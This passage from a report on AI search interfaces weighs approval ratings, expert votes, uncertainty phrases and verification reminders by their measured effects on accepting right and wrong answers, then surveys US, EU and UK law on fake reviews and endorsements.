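A search engine could remove its approval ratings. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* describes an experiment in which seeing counts of likes and shares in a simulated social media feed made users more vulnerable to low-credibility content. According to *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, high counts in that feed led to more sharing and less fact-checking. The second paper suggests hiding the counts on false posts but says researchers still need to test this. The suggestion is of little use for AI search,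 since a company that knew which answers were false could withdraw them.

Removing all ratings would probably have a small effect. If it undid the rise in acceptance estimated earlier from Li and Aral's experiment, and 80 of 100 answers were right, people would reject about 2.4 more right answers and 0.8 more wrong ones. Removing ratings would then be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it is for the traveller. Readers would also lose the warning that a low rating gives.

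*When Sheep Shop* (2018) found clear evidence on two beer-rating websites that early ratings influence later ones. It notes that if a site hides a product's ratings until there are ten, the first ten will be independent. Doing the same for an AI answer would keep the first few votes from influencing the rest, but it would not help if the same fluent paragraph misled all ten voters.

The drawback of a delay is that people can't build on each other's judgments. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016), voters on explanations for course questions seemed to find good explanations more effectively when they could see earlier votes, apparently because the votes directed their attention to promising candidates. That benefit depends on having several explanations to choose from. AI search usually shows one answer, so a delay should do less harm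 there.

### Counting checks instead of approvals

The traveller would learn more from a line such as "340 readers compared this with the embassy's page" than from "87% of users found this helpful". The support for such displays comes from Biswas's simulation, which assumes that people who see others checking will check more themselves. They might instead check less, reasoning that 340 people have already done it.

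An accurate count of how many readers checked the sources could also discourage checking. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at a citation on only about one answer in ten. If a display showed that 10% of readers had opened a source, everyone would see that hardly anyone checks, which is the signal that drives the loop. Reporting what the checkers found would be safer, for example that 34 of 40 readers who opened the source said it supported the answer. A reader might then accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but only if those 40 people read the source properly.

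### Low ratings and expert votes

Low ratings can warn people about an answer, though many companies would rather not show them. *The Misleading count* describes experiments in which social media posts carried a count of users who had marked them "misleading". The higher the count, the less likely participants were to share misinformation. Both the absolute count and its size relative to the likes seemed to matter. Counts in the hundreds or thousands that equaled 30% of the likes reduced sharing about as much as counts of at most 199 that equaled 80% of the likes. These were exploratory results about sharing false posts, so they don't show how many true posts people would decide not to share.

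The film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues showed a drawback to peer disagreement, which lowered acceptance of the AI's correct verdicts almost as much as acceptance of its wrong ones. Participants also spent longer on each review if their peers disagreed with the AI at least half the time. The disagreement may have made them look again, but with no clear benefit.

Votes from verified experts should be more accurate than votes from everyone. Liao and Sundar propose that a cue deserves trust if its makers use it truthfully, it reflects how good the system is, and it leads users to trust the system about as much as they should. They recommend cues that are hard to produce, such as certification by an established review board, because these are harder to fake. An endorsement from a named consular officer, who has a reputation to lose, should therefore be more trustworthy than an approval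 percentage, which is easy to invent.

Experts can still lead people away from correct answers. In the health-headline experiment described earlier, disagreement from a made-up expert lowered acceptance of the AI's correct verdicts by 4 to 6 points. Experts also can't read every version of every answer, so a search engine could ask them to review only doubtful cases, such as answers that users are slow to agree on. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, this worked poorly when many users trusted the AI heavily, because those users agreed at once and the answer never went to an expert.

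### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI can also express uncertainty in the text of its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that got four right. For two of the groups that saw answers, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems".

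People who saw plain AI answers got 64% of the questions right, compared with 73% for those who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" and 74% for those without AI. The improvement from "It's not clear" was smaller and could be due to chance. "I'm not sure" also seems to have encouraged checking, since people in that group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it.

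An exploratory analysis found that, among participants who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers, the phrase lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 48% and of right answers from 92% to 89%. These participants also rejected 44% of the wrong answers that appeared without the phrase, compared with 33% among people who never saw it. An occasional admission of doubt may remind people that the other answers could be wrong too.

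Those answers came from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, and later experiments had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities such as the number of jellybeans in a picture, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, people with the reminder followed 44% of wrong advice instead of 56%, and 71% of right advice instead of 66%, though the increase for right advice could be due to chance. Highlighting uncertain words reduced reliance on wrong advice to 38%, but also seemed to reduce reliance on right advice, to 52%. Neither display clearly improved people's use of advice in the estimation task.

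Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty displays on 192 people with eight difficult medical questions. Some participants saw one score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw words shaded by uncertainty. None of these displays made people's answers detectably more accurate. The single score did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, while shaded words increased agreement. People who saw scores for each step clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any scores, perhaps because the breakdown felt like a substitute for checking.

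These results may differ from Kim and colleagues' because a phrase like "I'm not sure" is hard to misread, while a shaded page mostly marks words as fairly certain. The scores were also the AI's own estimates, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident even when wrong. Highlighting did lower trust in Li and Aral's experiment, where the colours reflected what Google had found elsewhere rather than the AI's own estimates.

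### What a warning costs in right answers

The table lists the experiments that reported results for right and wrong answers separately. Their tasks and methods differ, so changes within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A peer disagrees (film reviews) | 79% → 55% | 87% → 67% |
| "I'm not sure" (medical) | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
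| "It's not clear" (medical) | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Reminder to verify (logic) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted (logic) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| One score for the answer (medical) | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| Words shaded by uncertainty (medical) | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |

Since most AI search answers are right, a warning that appears at random can easily do more harm than good. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and "I'm not sure" appears on all of them. At the rates in the table, people would reject about 2.4 more right answers and 1.7 more wrong ones. To increase the number of correct decisions, the share of wrong answers with the phrase would have to be at least 1.4 times the share of right answers with it. The required ratio is about 3.1 for "It's not clear" and about 3.3 for a peer's disagreement.

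These ratios are rough, especially for the two phrases, whose effects Kim and colleagues estimated imprecisely. The ratios also give both kinds of error equal weight. Still, they suggest that an AI with only a modest ability to recognise its own errors could help people by admitting doubt, while low ratings would need to identify wrong answers much more reliably to help.

Of the displays in the table, the reminder to verify looks best, because using it doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong, and it did no apparent harm when answers were right. But it worked on only one of two tasks, and each participant answered just four questions. People who see the same reminder under every answer may soon stop reading it.

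Companies also have a reason to avoid these displays. Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use the AI if it sometimes said "I'm not sure", and participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* rated GPT-4o's advice as less helpful when it came with a reminder or highlighting. A company that chose its displays by how much users liked them might well remove the ones that reduce overreliance.

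### Fabricated endorsements and the law

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and it counts ratings without text as reviews. It also bans buying or selling fake likes, followers and similar signs of influence on social media if the buyer or seller should have known they were fake. A company that invented the 87% could fall under this rule, and would almost certainly violate the general US ban on deceptive business practices.

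The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has contained similar bans since May 2022. Traders may not submit or commission false reviews or endorsements, or misrepresent genuine ones, to promote products. The preamble to the amending law gives fake "likes" as an example. It also describes transferring a user's approval of one piece of online content to related content, so that the user seems to approve of both. A search engine that collected votes on one version of an AI answer and showed them beside another would be doing something very similar.

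The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also prohibits publishing reviews, or information derived from them such as average ratings, in a misleading way. This includes hiding negative reviews while showing positive ones, so a company that displayed only its high ratings could risk breaking the law. Publishers must take reasonable steps to keep fake reviews off their sites, and the competition regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

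All three sets of rules were written mainly for shopping. They apply most clearly to votes on an answer that recommends a hotel or a laptop, especially if the seller paid for the votes. A thumbs-up on an answer about passport rules is less certain to count as a product review, though a regulator could argue that the AI search service is the product.

Genuine ratings that are a poor guide to accuracy are mostly outside these rules, because nobody has invented or altered the votes. The display might still mislead people if "87% of users" suggests thousands of people, or if the company implies that the voters checked the facts. But none of the three laws requires a company to check whether its right answers get higher ratings than its wrong ones before it publishes those ratings.
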